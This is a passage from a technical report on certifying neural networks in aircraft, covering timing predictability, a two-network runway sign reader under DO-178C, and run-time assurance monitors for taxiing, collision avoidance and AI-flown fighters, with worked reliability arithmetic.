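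Aït-Aïssa and colleagues use this regularity in ACETONE, a tool that turns a trained network into C code. They calculated an upper limit on the running time of each layer in an image-recognition network based on GoogLeNet. The limits added up to 29 billion processor cycles, with two layers accounting for more than 80% of the total. Spreading the network over four cores with a fixed schedule reduced the total by only 8%, because those two layers still had to run one after the other.

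Contention remained a problem even between cores running parts of the same network. The team allowed for it with a safety margin and left the detailed analysis to others. In tests on a real four-core chip, loading the input took much longer when all four cores did it at once. The analysis tool didn't support the test chip, so the team calculated the limits for a different processor. The measurements therefore can't show how accurate those limits are.

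A network's regular memory use also helps protect other programs. If the network reads 25 megabytes of weights for every image, the developer can include that figure in the processor's memory budget before the first flight. Combined tests are also more informative because the network's memory traffic changes little from one image to the next.

*MultiVic* (Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues, 2025) presents a processor designed around this property. Each calculating core has its own small memory, which the other calculating cores can't access. A separate management core moves data between these memories and main memory, following a schedule that engineers fix before the program runs. The calculating cores therefore never compete for memory. The only remaining timing variation comes from main memory, and the schedule has to allow for its worst case.

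The team tested several versions of the design on a programmable chip, multiplying two 1,024-by-1,024 matrices 100 times on each. The running times varied very little. The eight-core version took about 7.3 seconds per multiplication at the test speed of 100 megahertz, so the test measured predictability on a slow prototype. The team hasn't yet built the compiler that would schedule a complete network. The approach also depends on data moving the same way for every input. A network that skips calculations for easy images would save time on average, but its schedule would need further assumptions about the worst case.

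## A runway sign reader built from two different neural networks

Partitioning and timing protection can stop a neural network from disturbing other software, but they don't catch a wrong answer that arrives on time. One way to catch such an error is to run a second, differently built network on the same image and compare the results. Researchers from the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center tried this with a hypothetical system that reads airport signs. They first argued that a single network could meet Level D under existing standards, then added a second network to reach Level C.

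### What the system does

Taxiing pilots use airport signs to work out where they are and where they may go. Red signs give mandatory instructions and yellow signs give information. *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) describes a runway sign classifier that shrinks images from a forward-facing camera to 128 by 128 pixels. A neural network draws a box around each sign and labels it as mandatory or information. Standard character-recognition software then reads the text inside the box.

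The team considered three uses for the same network. In the first, the system reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, so a failure would have only minor effects and Level D is enough. In the second, it warns the pilot about a sign such as "do not enter" and brakes the aircraft if the pilot doesn't react, which the team rated Level C. In the third, it guides a fully autonomous aircraft as it taxis, which would need Level B or A.

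### One network and 500 simulated images

For the first use, the team chose YOLOv2, a compact object detector. They found no public collection of airport sign images, so they wrote a program that moved a virtual camera along taxi routes in the FlightGear flight simulator. The program calculated where each sign appeared in the picture and produced about 30 labelled images a minute. The final set had 500 images, with 55% for training, 15% for tuning and 30% for testing. The team also hand-labelled about 50 frames from YouTube cockpit videos.

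The network had to detect at least 95% of signs correctly, with the right label and a box that overlapped the true one by more than 50%. At first, it did worse on the test images than on the tuning images. The team found that the most common causes were too few training images for a particular condition and badly placed boxes in the simulated data. After the team made corrections and retrained the network, it scored above 99% on the simulated and real test images combined.

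That score is probably somewhat too high, because the team used failures on the test images to decide what to fix. About 50 real frames are also too few to show how the network would perform at airports in general. The team presented this part as a demonstration of the method, not a full test.

### The argument for Level D

The team assessed the network against 11 DO-178C objectives for developing and verifying Level D software:

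- **Development:** Developers write high-level requirements, report derived ones to the safety engineers, define the architecture, and produce and load the program.
- **Requirements:** The high-level requirements comply with the system's requirements, trace to them, and are accurate and consistent.
- **Testing:** The program meets its high-level requirements, handles abnormal inputs and works on the target computer, and the tests cover every high-level requirement.

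Most of the other Level D objectives concern planning, configuration management, quality assurance and dealings with the certification authority. The team judged that machine learning does not significantly affect these objectives.

The written requirements and the training images together served as the high-level requirements. Reviewers checked the images for accuracy and confirmed that every requirement had at least one test image. The robustness tests used dark or unclear scenes, as well as objects that carried text but weren't signs. Reviewing images by hand is practical for a set of 500 but would be much harder for a network trained on millions.

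None of these objectives requires anyone to explain what an individual weight does. Dmitriev and colleagues had pointed out in their earlier analysis that Level D requires no evidence about low-level requirements or structural coverage. Without this evidence, a network might have unintended behaviour that no test has revealed. The consequences are easier to accept at Level D, because if the system reads out the wrong sign, the pilot can look at the real one.

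DO-178C accepts the same gap in evidence for conventional Level D software. However, if engineers suspect a problem, they can't read a network's weights the way they can usually read conventional code.

The case study did not include tests on flight hardware, which the team expected to run by conventional methods. The earlier analysis considered only Level D software, so it also excluded the objective to confirm partitioning integrity.

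### Adding a second network

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) designed a version for the second use, in which the system can brake the aircraft. They kept YOLOv2 and added Faster R-CNN, another object detector. YOLOv2 finds and labels signs in a single stage, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that might contain a sign and then classifies them.

| | First network | Second network |
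|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLOv2, single-stage | Faster R-CNN, two-stage |
| Main image-processing network | DarkNet-19, with 19 layers | ResNet50, with 50 layers |
| Development tools | MATLAB | Python and PyTorch |
| Source of training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |
| Developers | One person or group | Different people |

The team kept the two image collections in separate repositories so images could not leak from one to the other. The requirements also call for different electronic hardware for each network and different people to verify each one. The study tested the networks as models, so it didn't demonstrate the separate hardware.

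A safety monitor compares the two results for each image. If the labels match and the boxes overlap enough, it forwards YOLOv2's result. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid. The design has no third network to resolve the disagreement and, unlike some others, no conventional backup function to take over.

The monitor measures overlap by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that don't touch score 0. The team set the minimum at 0.32, which is fairly lenient. If two boxes are the same size but one is shifted right by half its width, they share half a box and together cover one and a half, so the score is 0.5 ÷ 1.5 = 0.33 and the monitor accepts the result.

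The team chose this threshold to keep the system's output available more than 95% of the time. At ten images a second, the minimum rate in the requirements, 95% availability would mean an average of one invalid image every two seconds. The team did not base the threshold on how far a box could be from the sign before the error became dangerous.

The average overlap on the FlightGear test images was 0.66. This is modest evidence that the second network can generalise, because it was trained on images from a different simulator. The paper also gives a standard deviation of 0.54, but scores between 0 and 1 with this average can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.47. Readers therefore can't use the published statistics to check the 95% figure.

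The second network achieved an average precision of 100% on its own test images. The paper doesn't report what share of the real signs the network found, although a missed "do not enter" sign could be the more dangerous error.

The monitor compares labels and boxes but not the text on the signs. If both networks find a sign correctly and the character-recognition software misreads a letter, the monitor won't detect the mistake. That software would need its own evidence, and if it also contains a neural network, the original certification problem applies to it too.

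### How much of Level C the design meets

Dmitriev and colleagues analysed 23 objectives that apply at Level C but not at Level D. Three of these came from the DO-178C supplement on model-based development. They left out source code and supporting processes such as planning because they expected conventional methods to work for those.

The team reported meeting 14 of the 23 directly, mainly through reviews and tests of the networks. Another four concern tests of the executable program, and the team covered these by testing the models instead. They justified the remaining five by pointing to the two-network architecture.

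The detailed analysis supports only four of those five: the ones concerning derived low-level requirements, tracing low-level requirements, test coverage of low-level requirements and statement coverage. For the fifth, data and control coupling, conventional methods would work according to the analysis, but the study didn't apply them. An applicant would need to apply them, because the monitor depends on data from both networks.

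The second network therefore doesn't make either network traceable or make coverage more meaningful. The team argues that these gaps matter less because the monitor should catch an error that only one network makes. For those four objectives, the case for Level C depends on the networks rarely making the same error.

### The rules for dissimilar software

DO-178C's guidance on dissimilar software (section 2.4.2) carries over from DO-178B, the 1992 edition of *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. According to that edition, separate development may avoid some sources of errors shared between versions, but the degree of dissimilarity "is not usually measurable". Any work done before the versions separate can also introduce the same error into both.

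DO-178B says developers usually add dissimilar versions as extra protection after they have met the verification objectives for the software level. It allows less verification of each version if the safety assessment accepts that the function could be lost as a result. The sign reader relies on this allowance because its second network substitutes for some of the verification evidence.

The permission to use two Level D networks comes from ARP4754A, SAE International's 2010 guidance for developing civil aircraft and their systems. Sorokos, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Automating Allocation of Development Assurance Levels*, explain how the guidance assigns levels. Engineers first find the smallest combinations of failures that could cause each failure condition. A component that can cause the condition alone gets the full level. If two independent components must fail together,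 engineers can keep one at the full level and lower the other by up to two levels, or lower both by one.

The next table shows the choices for two components, based on the simplified rules in Pothon's *Dissimilar tools* (2015).

| Failure condition | One component can cause it | Keep one at the full level | Lower both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | A, with the other at C or higher | B and B |
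| Hazardous | B | B, with the other at D or higher | C and C |
| Major | C | C, with the other's level set by its own effects | D and D |

The team lowered both networks in the sign reader to Level D, an approach it had studied in *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (2022). DO-178B would have required special justification for this, because it called for at least one parallel component to keep the full level. One network would then have needed Level C evidence, which the team was trying to avoid.

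The lower levels apply only to failures that require both networks to be wrong. An error in the monitor alone could put a false sign on the output, so the monitor needs Level C. The software that prepares the camera images also needs Level C if an error there could mislead both networks.

Either network can also cause a loss of output by itself, because one bad result creates a disagreement. Level D is therefore justified only if losing the output has no more than a minor effect. This is plausible when a pilot can still see the signs, but much less so on an autonomous aircraft that needs them to find its way.

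Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, add that designers can take credit for an architecture only once. Suppose a sign reader contributes to a hazardous failure condition, but an independent runway-warning system must also fail before the condition occurs. The designers could use that independence to lower both systems from Level B to Level C. They couldn't then use the two networks inside the sign reader to lower each network further, to Level D.

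### What partitioning adds to the independence claim

Without partitioning, one software error could defeat the comparison. If YOLOv2's program mistakenly wrote its result over the memory that holds Faster R-CNN's result, the monitor would compare YOLOv2's box with a copy of itself, find a perfect match and pass it on. Separate partitions would block this write. Separate computers would also keep the programs apart, provided the monitor stored the two results where neither network could change the other's.

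If a Level D network shares a computer with the Level C monitor, the applicant must also confirm the integrity of the partitions. The team did not assess this objective in any of its published analyses of the sign reader. Leaving it out was reasonable when all the software was Level D, but the two-network design mixes levels.

Even perfect partitioning meets only some of the requirements for independence. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A*, an older edition of its safety assessment guidance, treats "isolation" and "independence" as the same thing, meaning that one component's failure doesn't cause another's. As Sorokos and colleagues explain, ARP4754A's concept of independence also covers errors that arise because functions share requirements or components share a development process.

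Suppose wet snow covers most of a red sign, and both networks label it as yellow. Even if the networks run in separate partitions on separate computers and cannot affect each other, they make the same mistake because the same snow obscures the sign for both. Their labels match, so the monitor passes on the wrong label.

Fenn and colleagues draw a similar distinction for machine-learning functions with run-time monitors. They think partitioning could in principle stop a failure of the function from causing the monitor to fail, but they are less sure that a monitor can detect every failure of the function in all operating conditions.

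### How often both networks might be wrong

Suppose each network mislabels 1 image in 100. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of images, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose a tenth of each network's errors come from difficult images that mislead both. These shared errors affect 0.001 of images. Each network's remaining errors affect 0.009 of images, and they coincide by chance on about 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081. Both networks are therefore wrong on about 0.00108 of images, or roughly 1 in 1,000.

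| Share of each network's errors that the other also makes because of a common cause | Images on which both are wrong, per million |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 1% | 198 |
| 10% | 1,081 |
| 50% | 5,025 |
| All | 10,000 |

If 1% of the errors have a common cause, the number of images that both networks get wrong nearly doubles. At 10%, shared causes account for more than nine-tenths of those images. Improving the networks also helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If the shared proportion stays the same, halving both error rates cuts chance coincidences to a quarter but shared errors only to half.

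The monitor can't catch any of these double labelling errors if the boxes overlap, because with only two labels, networks that are both wrong must choose the same one. The networks also agree when both miss a sign, and then there are no boxes to compare.

At ten images a second, an error on 1 image in 10,000 would occur on average once every 17 minutes of continuous sign reading. If the two networks share a tenth of their errors, the average interval falls to about a minute and a half. The system could wait for several matching results before it brakes, but successive images of the same snow-covered sign look much alike, so both networks might misread all of them.

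### Evidence that the networks fail differently

Dmitriev and colleagues recognised that training both networks on the same images could cause common errors. Their answer was to use different simulators, network designs, development tools and developers. They also considered the distribution of overlap scores consistent with dissimilar networks. But that distribution only shows that the networks often draw their boxes differently, and two networks that did so around every sign could still mislabel the same signs.

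*DeepXplore*, the paper that proposed measuring neuron coverage, provides some support for comparing networks. It searched for inputs on which several networks trained for the same task disagreed, and found thousands. Separately trained networks therefore make different mistakes, and comparing them can expose many errors. But a search for disagreements can't find inputs on which all the networks make the same mistake, so it doesn't measure how common such inputs are.

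The sign reader study doesn't report how many images both networks got wrong, and its original FlightGear test set, with about 150 images, was too small to show whether their errors were independent. If each network had an error rate of 1 in 100, the expected number of double errors would be 0.015 if the errors were independent and 0.16 if a tenth were shared. The most likely result in both cases is no double errors. That result would show with 95% confidence only that the double-error rate was below about 1 in 50.

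The team would need about 30,000 separate test images with no double errors to show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Its simulator could produce that many images in about 17 hours, at 30 a minute. The test would be worthwhile, but its result would apply only to the conditions the simulator reproduces, and nearly identical frames would not count as separate images.

The two networks also have several possible sources of shared error:

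- **Data requirements:** Both image collections follow the same list of airports, weather, times of day and camera positions. The list covers distances from 10 to 16 metres, although the system must recognise signs up to 75 metres away. If neither collection includes more distant signs, both networks may fail on them.
- **Simulated images:** The simulators are different, but both might omit the same real-world effects, such as glare from a wet sign or dirt on the lens.
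- **Initial weights:** Developers often start from weights that someone else has trained on a large public image collection. The paper doesn't say whether both networks started from weights trained on the same collection.
- **Software libraries:** Pothon argues that two development tools can't count as dissimilar if they share code such as libraries. By the same reasoning, an error in a mathematical library could affect both networks even if their developers worked separately.
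- **Camera:** Both networks receive images from the same camera, so a blurred or obstructed view could mislead both.

The team tried to find gaps in the data by tagging each image with the requirements it represented, then using a tool to chart how well the images covered those requirements. This can reveal that a collection has too few images of fog, for example, but it misses any condition left out of the requirements, which are the same for both networks.

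A third network trained from the same list would have the same weakness. Fenn and colleagues suggest using different sensors as well as different detection methods, so that the channels don't all depend on the same view. For a sign reader, the second channel could compare the aircraft's satellite position with an airport map. Snow on a sign would not affect that channel, although an outdated map or a poor satellite signal could. Adding cameras, as in a later three-camera design for runway steering, protects against a fault in one camera, but snow could still hide the sign from all of them.

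## Neural networks flown with a conventional safety monitor

The two networks in the sign reader can make the same mistake because both learned the same task from similar images. Run-time assurance instead uses conventional software to monitor a single network. Engineers write this software from requirements and verify it in the usual way. It must detect when the network is leading the aircraft into danger and then keep the aircraft safe by simpler means, but it doesn't have to do the network's job as well as the network does.

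### Propose, check and switch

In every cycle, the network produces an output, such as a steering command. A monitor checks the output, the state of the aircraft, or both. If the check succeeds, a switch passes on the network's output. If it fails, the switch connects a backup function instead, which might follow a cruder steering rule or apply the brakes.

The monitor has to act early enough for the backup function to work. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 10 metres a second and must stay within 8 metres of the centreline. The backup function brakes at one metre per second squared, so the aircraft needs 50 metres to stop. If the network has steered slightly to the right, so that the aircraft moves 5 centimetres sideways for every metre forward, it drifts another 2.5 metres while braking. Detecting the problem and applying the brakes takes one second, which adds half a metre, and the monitor's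 position estimate could be wrong by a metre. The monitor therefore has to trigger the backup function when it measures an offset of 4 metres, half the limit.

The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues built this reasoning into the Simplex architecture, which *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification* (Goodloe, Scott and Perez, 2024) dates to the 1990s. Simplex pairs a high-performance controller with a simpler one that engineers can trust. Engineers define an envelope of safe states and use it to decide when the monitor should switch to the trusted controller (*Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, 2019). In the taxiing example, the envelope ends at 4 metres for that speed and direction.

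Aviation used this pattern before anyone applied it to neural networks. Fenn and colleagues cite the automatic ground collision avoidance system, which predicts whether an aircraft can still avoid the ground and flies an escape manoeuvre if the pilot does not act in time.

According to NASA, its work on automated flight prompted the standards body ASTM to set up a working group, which published F3269 in October 2017. The first edition covered unmanned aircraft, and the current one (ASTM, 2021) covers aircraft systems more generally and includes a machine-learning autopilot among its examples. Cofer (2020) writes in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* that the approach is commercially attractive because, if the FAA accepted the monitor and architecture as sufficient, a manufacturer could keep improving the function inside them without having the whole aircraft certified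 again.

### The levels of the monitor and the network

Under section 2.4.3 of DO-178C, on safety monitoring, the monitor takes the software level that matches the most severe failure condition the monitored function could cause. The monitored function can then take the lower level that matches its complete loss, but only if the monitor detects the faults it is designed to detect under all necessary conditions and no fault that causes the hazard also disables the monitor.

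If a network steers an aircraft on the ground and wrong steering could be catastrophic, the monitor has to be Level A, and so do the switch and the backup function that act on its output. Losing the network is a minor failure if the aircraft just stops and waits for a tug, so on this reasoning alone the network could be Level D.

ARP4754A is stricter, because it lets even an independent component drop by no more than two levels. Fenn and colleagues therefore conclude that a network inside a Level A wrapper must be at least Level C. The network then still has to meet the objectives on low-level requirements and structural coverage, which networks can't meet in a useful way. A monitor is more helpful for a hazardous failure condition, where the same rule allows Level B for the monitor and Level D for the network.

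Other standards require less evidence about the network itself. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) applies IEC 61508. If the monitor is sufficiently independent, it takes over the integrity level assigned to the learned component, and developers can treat that component as unrelated to safety. ASTM describes run-time assurance as an alternative or addition to design-time assurance. However, according to AI Standards Hub's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the safety assessment, rather than the ASTM standard, sets the level each component must meet, so a civil applicant is still subject to ARP4754A and its Level C minimum.

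### What partitioning has to protect

Goodloe points out in *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification* that run-time checking protects a system only if engineers can trust the checks. When the monitor shares a computer with the network, part of that trust depends on partitioning. The network must not be able to corrupt the memory of the monitor, switch or backup function, or stop them from finishing on time, even if they all run on the same multicore processor.

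The configuration table has to route every command from the network through the switch. If the table also contained a direct channel from the network to the steering, the monitor could reject a command that the steering had already executed. The switch must also treat a missing or outdated message as a rejection.

The monitor's inputs need as much protection as its memory. Developers usually put conventional code in front of a network to rescale numbers or replace missing values. Fenn and colleagues warn that developers may be tempted to give the monitor these prepared inputs too. If an error makes that code keep repeating an old position after the sensor has reported a new one, the network steers by the old position, and the monitor compares the result with the same old position and detects no error. Either the preparation code must have the same software level as the monitor, or the monitor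 must get the original data through a separate channel.

Designers also have to decide whether the backup function runs all the time. If it starts only after a rejection, it may need several cycles to produce a good command. Running it in every cycle uses more processor time, but the switch then always has a current command.

With these protections, the network can't stop the monitor from working. The monitor still has to tell good outputs from bad ones, and engineers have tried very different ways to do this.

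### Following a taxiway centreline

TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the centreline of a runway or taxiway. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a 24-layer version that takes a camera image and estimates the aircraft's distance from the line in metres and its heading error in degrees. A conventional controller uses these two estimates to steer. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), the camera sits on the right wing, and Boeing's main requirement was to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the line.

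Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, added monitors that estimate the distance from the line without using the network.

| Monitor | How it estimates the distance from the line | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the velocity that GPS measures | Normally |
| Computer vision | Finds the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection | If GPS is unavailable or less accurate |
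| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | If neither of the others is available |

The order of preference reflects how quickly the position errors grow. If the inertial sensor's measurement of sideways acceleration is off by one centimetre per second squared, the position estimate is off by half a metre after ten seconds and 18 metres after a minute. A constant error in GPS velocity makes the position error grow more slowly, and the vision monitor can reset the GPS estimate whenever it has a better view of the line.

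The system uses the best available estimate to predict where the aircraft would stop, then orders it to continue at normal speed, slow down or halt. The option to slow down avoids many unnecessary stops, which are a hazard to other aircraft on the runway. In the earlier example, halving the speed cuts the braking distance from 50 metres to 12.5 and the total sideways drift from 3 metres to less than 1. The monitor could then wait until the offset reached about 6 metres before ordering a halt. Slowing down also allows time for the network's estimate to improve and for the monitors' estimates to become more certain. Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, which helps determine when to resume normal speed.

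To test the design, the team deliberately trained the network badly. They trained one version only on morning images and had it steer at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. In both cases, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer's presentation shows individual runs but gives no total or rate of missed hazards and needless stops, so it shows that the mechanism can work but not how reliably. Changes in light were also a fairly easy test for this design because they don't affect GPS.

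Markings that look like a centreline would be harder to handle, because the network and the vision monitor share a camera and the same markings might mislead both. If the vision monitor then reset the GPS estimate to the wrong position, the GPS monitor would start from that error too. The inertial monitor wouldn't help, because it takes its starting position from one of the other two. All three monitors could end up with the same wrong position, even though they appear to be independent. Designers could reduce this risk by rejecting any reset that moves the GPS estimate further than its known error allows.

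Cofer's team used formal specifications to generate the software that selects a monitor and orders the aircraft to slow or stop. The software comes with a proof that it meets those specifications, which removes one source of error from the part of the system that most needs to be right. Engineers still have to establish that the specified distances and speeds are safe for a particular aircraft.

The demonstration also shows why the network is useful even when the monitor can find the centreline. A monitor that only has to keep the aircraft on the pavement can tolerate an error of a metre or two, while the network has to steer accurately. This advantage disappears if the safety limit is as tight as the performance requirement. Cofer notes that engineers may not be able to build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network.

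### Avoiding another aircraft

In the same DARPA-funded programme, Boeing trained a network to plan a route around another aircraft, the intruder. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes the network, which has two hidden layers of 256 neurons each and is much smaller than an image-recognition network. Its eight inputs describe the speeds and headings of both aircraft, and the distance and direction to the intruder and to the aircraft's own destination.

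The network was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Training covered about a million simulated encounters, equivalent to three years of flying. The simplified, two-dimensional simulation limited the aircraft's turn rate to 3 degrees per second. The real aircraft, a Cessna 208 Caravan, could turn at 5 degrees per second, so it should always be able to fly the turns the network selected.

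A program runs the network repeatedly against the simplified simulation to produce a route of 20 waypoints, spaced 20 seconds apart, in less than 60 milliseconds. The aircraft's existing controller, not the network, then flies the route. This makes monitoring much easier, because other software can examine the whole route before the aircraft follows any of it.

*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes the monitor that Collins added. When another aircraft comes too close, the network and a conventional backup planner each propose a route. The monitor predicts the other aircraft's path and the path its own aircraft would fly under each plan, then assesses whether the two would stay far enough apart. A selector chooses a plan, and a switch sends it to the system that flies the aircraft. The monitor has an advantage over the network because checking a proposed route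 is simpler than devising a good one.

In more than 10,000 simulated encounters, the network avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98% of the time, but Osipychev and colleagues considered it unsuitable for use without a safety layer. If the monitor missed only 1 in 10,000 of the failures, 1 encounter in 500,000 would end with an undetected bad plan. Even when the monitor detects a bad plan, the backup planner might not find a good one, because most of the failures began with the aircraft so close together that a conflict looked inevitable. Preventing those cases requires an earlier alert.

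Cofer's colleagues also found a weakness in the network itself using Marabou, a tool that proves properties of neural networks or finds counterexamples. The network always turned away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but it did not always turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. A monitor that predicts both aircraft's paths could catch this failure, and developers who know about it can test the monitor on such encounters.

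The team flew the system in 2021 at Grant County International Airport in Washington state, with a second aircraft as the intruder. Osipychev and colleagues left the flight data to a separate paper, which Cofer and colleagues published in 2022 as *Flight Test of a Collision Avoidance Neural Network with Run-Time Assurance*. Cofer's 2023 presentation shows ordinary encounters, a moving storm cell and a deliberately defective network, but doesn't give the number of flights or encounters. The demonstration is good evidence that a real aircraft can fly with the complete system. Most of the numerical evidence comes from the simulations, which cover only the network.

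The network and the monitor both depend on information that the intruding aircraft broadcasts about itself by radio. The network was trained on the assumption that this information was perfect and that the intruder wouldn't change course. If the broadcast position is 500 metres out, both planners plan around the wrong point and the monitor approves a plan that may be unsafe. A radar or camera could provide a separate check on the position. The monitor could also repeat its prediction every few seconds and trigger a new plan if the intruder turned.

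### Learned agents in a fighter

The US Air Force went further and let learned software manoeuvre a fighter directly. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School modified to imitate other aircraft. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that AI agents first flew it in December 2022 and spent two weeks in September 2023 in practice combat against an F-16 with a human pilot. According to *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI, one of the suppliers, trained its agents by reinforcement learning in millions of simulated dogfights a day.

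According to The Air Current, the X-62A's safety monitor is a system of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a trip disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, said the team did not change this system when it added the AI, and that the test points carried no more risk than normal F-16 flying.

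This kind of monitor checks only what the aircraft is doing, not the agent's tactics, so engineers could replace the agent without redesigning the limits. They needed that freedom because they were changing the software constantly. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the agents' original simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, and the team added them before the flights. DARPA (2023) acknowledged that the real aircraft behaved somewhat differently from the simulated one, although the first flights had no major problems. A monitor that measures the aircraft's actual state can detect the effects of such differences even if nobody predicted them.

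The pilots on board never had to take control from the AI during the flights before the dogfights. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 21 flights in that phase, while Edwards gives 21 as the total number of flights. Even if all 21 came before the dogfights, the lack of takeovers shows with 95% confidence only that pilots would need to intervene in fewer than about 1 flight in 7. The flights also show that pilots were willing to let learned software fly demanding manoeuvres with a monitor they already trusted in place.

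The arrangement would be hard to copy in a pilotless civil aircraft. After the safety trip stabilises the aircraft, a trained pilot takes over, whereas a pilotless design would need software that could complete the flight. A human backup also has limits in close combat. At a closing speed of 1,200 miles an hour, two aircraft 2,000 feet apart would meet in just over a second, so the automatic protection has to work without waiting for the pilot.

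The X-62A was a military test aircraft, and no civil authority certified its AI. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) consider neural network controllers difficult or impossible to certify under the US military's own airworthiness criteria, and they examine how run-time assurance could support the argument for certifying them. The Air Force and DARPA have not said who won the dogfights. Their announcements also omit how often the safety trips activated, a figure that would indicate how closely the agents approached the limits.

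Other military flights have followed. Saab (2025) announced that its Gripen E fighter had made three flights with Centaur, an AI agent from the defence company Helsing, the first on 28 May 2025. Breaking Defense's *In first, Saab tests AI-enabled combat capability on Gripen jets* reports that Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* instead reports that the first two flights used a simulator and that a pilot followed the agent's commands in the third. Saab built the aircraft and describes all three as flights in a Gripen E, so its account is probably more reliable. An undated report, BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests*, describes later X-62A flights in which Lockheed Martin's software practised evading missiles.

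The Gripen is the closest of these examples to partitioned civil avionics. Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI-controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* explains that the aircraft's design separates flight-critical software from mission software. Saab could therefore install and change Centaur without affecting the certification of the flight-critical software. The separation protects the flight-critical software from Centaur's programming errors, but something still has to limit the manoeuvres Centaur may request. Saab's announcement doesn't describe those limits.

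### Hazards that the monitor misses

A monitor like the X-62A's works well when engineers can express danger as a limit on speed, load or position. It is less useful when the aircraft stays within those limits until it is too late, as it might when a network steers towards an obstacle. Cofer writes that a monitor can also check the network's inputs, internal activity and outputs.

An input check could reject an unfamiliar scene before the network responds to it. However, Fenn and colleagues point out that many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves machine-learned, so they bring back the certification problem they were meant to solve. A conventional range check, like the helicopter weight estimator's, works for numbers but is much harder to write for an image. Networks also fail on some inputs that look ordinary, and engineers can't write a check for a weakness that hasn't been discovered.

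A monitor that checks only outputs doesn't require knowledge of how the network works, but its designers have to define a safe output without reference to the network's input. A steering command of 5 degrees left may be correct in a bend but dangerous on a straight taxiway.

Designers can give the monitor separate sensors instead. Fenn and colleagues report that researchers who favour a different architecture object to this, arguing that the main system will surely have better perception than its monitor, so the monitor may be wrong when the two disagree. The objection matters most when the monitor has to judge a complex scene. It has less force for TaxiNet, where GPS can measure position without interpreting an image.

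For NASA's work with the FAA, Neogi (2024) concludes in *Approach and Guiding Principles for Developing AI/ML Components and their Standards* that developers should begin with functions that have clear requirements, a way to check the answer and a way to intervene if it is wrong. Collision avoidance with known aircraft positions fits that description fairly well, but recognising any possible obstacle in a camera image does not.

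### How rarely a monitor may miss

Fault-detection coverage is the probability that a system detects a fault, given that the fault exists. *Formal Analysis of SEU Mitigation for Early Dependability and Performability Analysis* (2017) uses this definition for space electronics, and the same idea applies to hazardous outputs from a neural network.

Suppose a network produces one hazardous output every 1,000 flight hours, and the monitor misses 1 in 10,000 of them. An undetected hazardous output then occurs once every 10 million hours:

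10⁻³ per hour × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

That meets the target for a hazardous failure condition but is 100 times too frequent for a catastrophic one. Reaching one in a billion requires a monitor that misses no more than one in a million.

| Hazardous outputs the monitor misses | Undetected hazardous outputs per hour | Most severe failure condition whose target this meets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁵ | Major |
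| 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁷ | Hazardous |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10⁻⁹ | Catastrophic |

Monitors are attractive because, without one, the network itself would have to produce a hazardous output no more than once in a billion hours, a million times less often than in this example. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe argue that developers have to reserve part of the permitted rate of dangerous random failures for an AI system's statistical errors. If hardware failures used half of the allowance of one per billion hours, the monitor could miss no more than 1 in 2 million hazardous outputs.

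To show by testing, with 95% confidence, that a monitor misses fewer than 1 in a million hazardous outputs, testers would need about 3 million independent hazardous outputs and no misses. If the network produced one every 1,000 flight hours, collecting them would take 3 billion flight hours. Deliberately bad networks like those in the taxiing demonstration can produce failures much faster in simulation, but those failures have to resemble the ones a well-trained network would produce.

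The starting figure of one hazardous output per 1,000 hours is also uncertain. Fenn and colleagues note that the industry has no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for machine learning. As with the two sign-reading networks, errors in the network and its monitor can have a common cause. If 1% of the hazardous outputs come from markings that also mislead the monitor, it misses at least 1 in 100 however well it detects the rest, so the rate of undetected hazardous outputs is at least about 10⁻⁵ per hour. Designers would gain far more from a sensor that those markings can't mislead than from improving the monitor's response to the other 99%.

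### Needless switching and a backup that cannot recover

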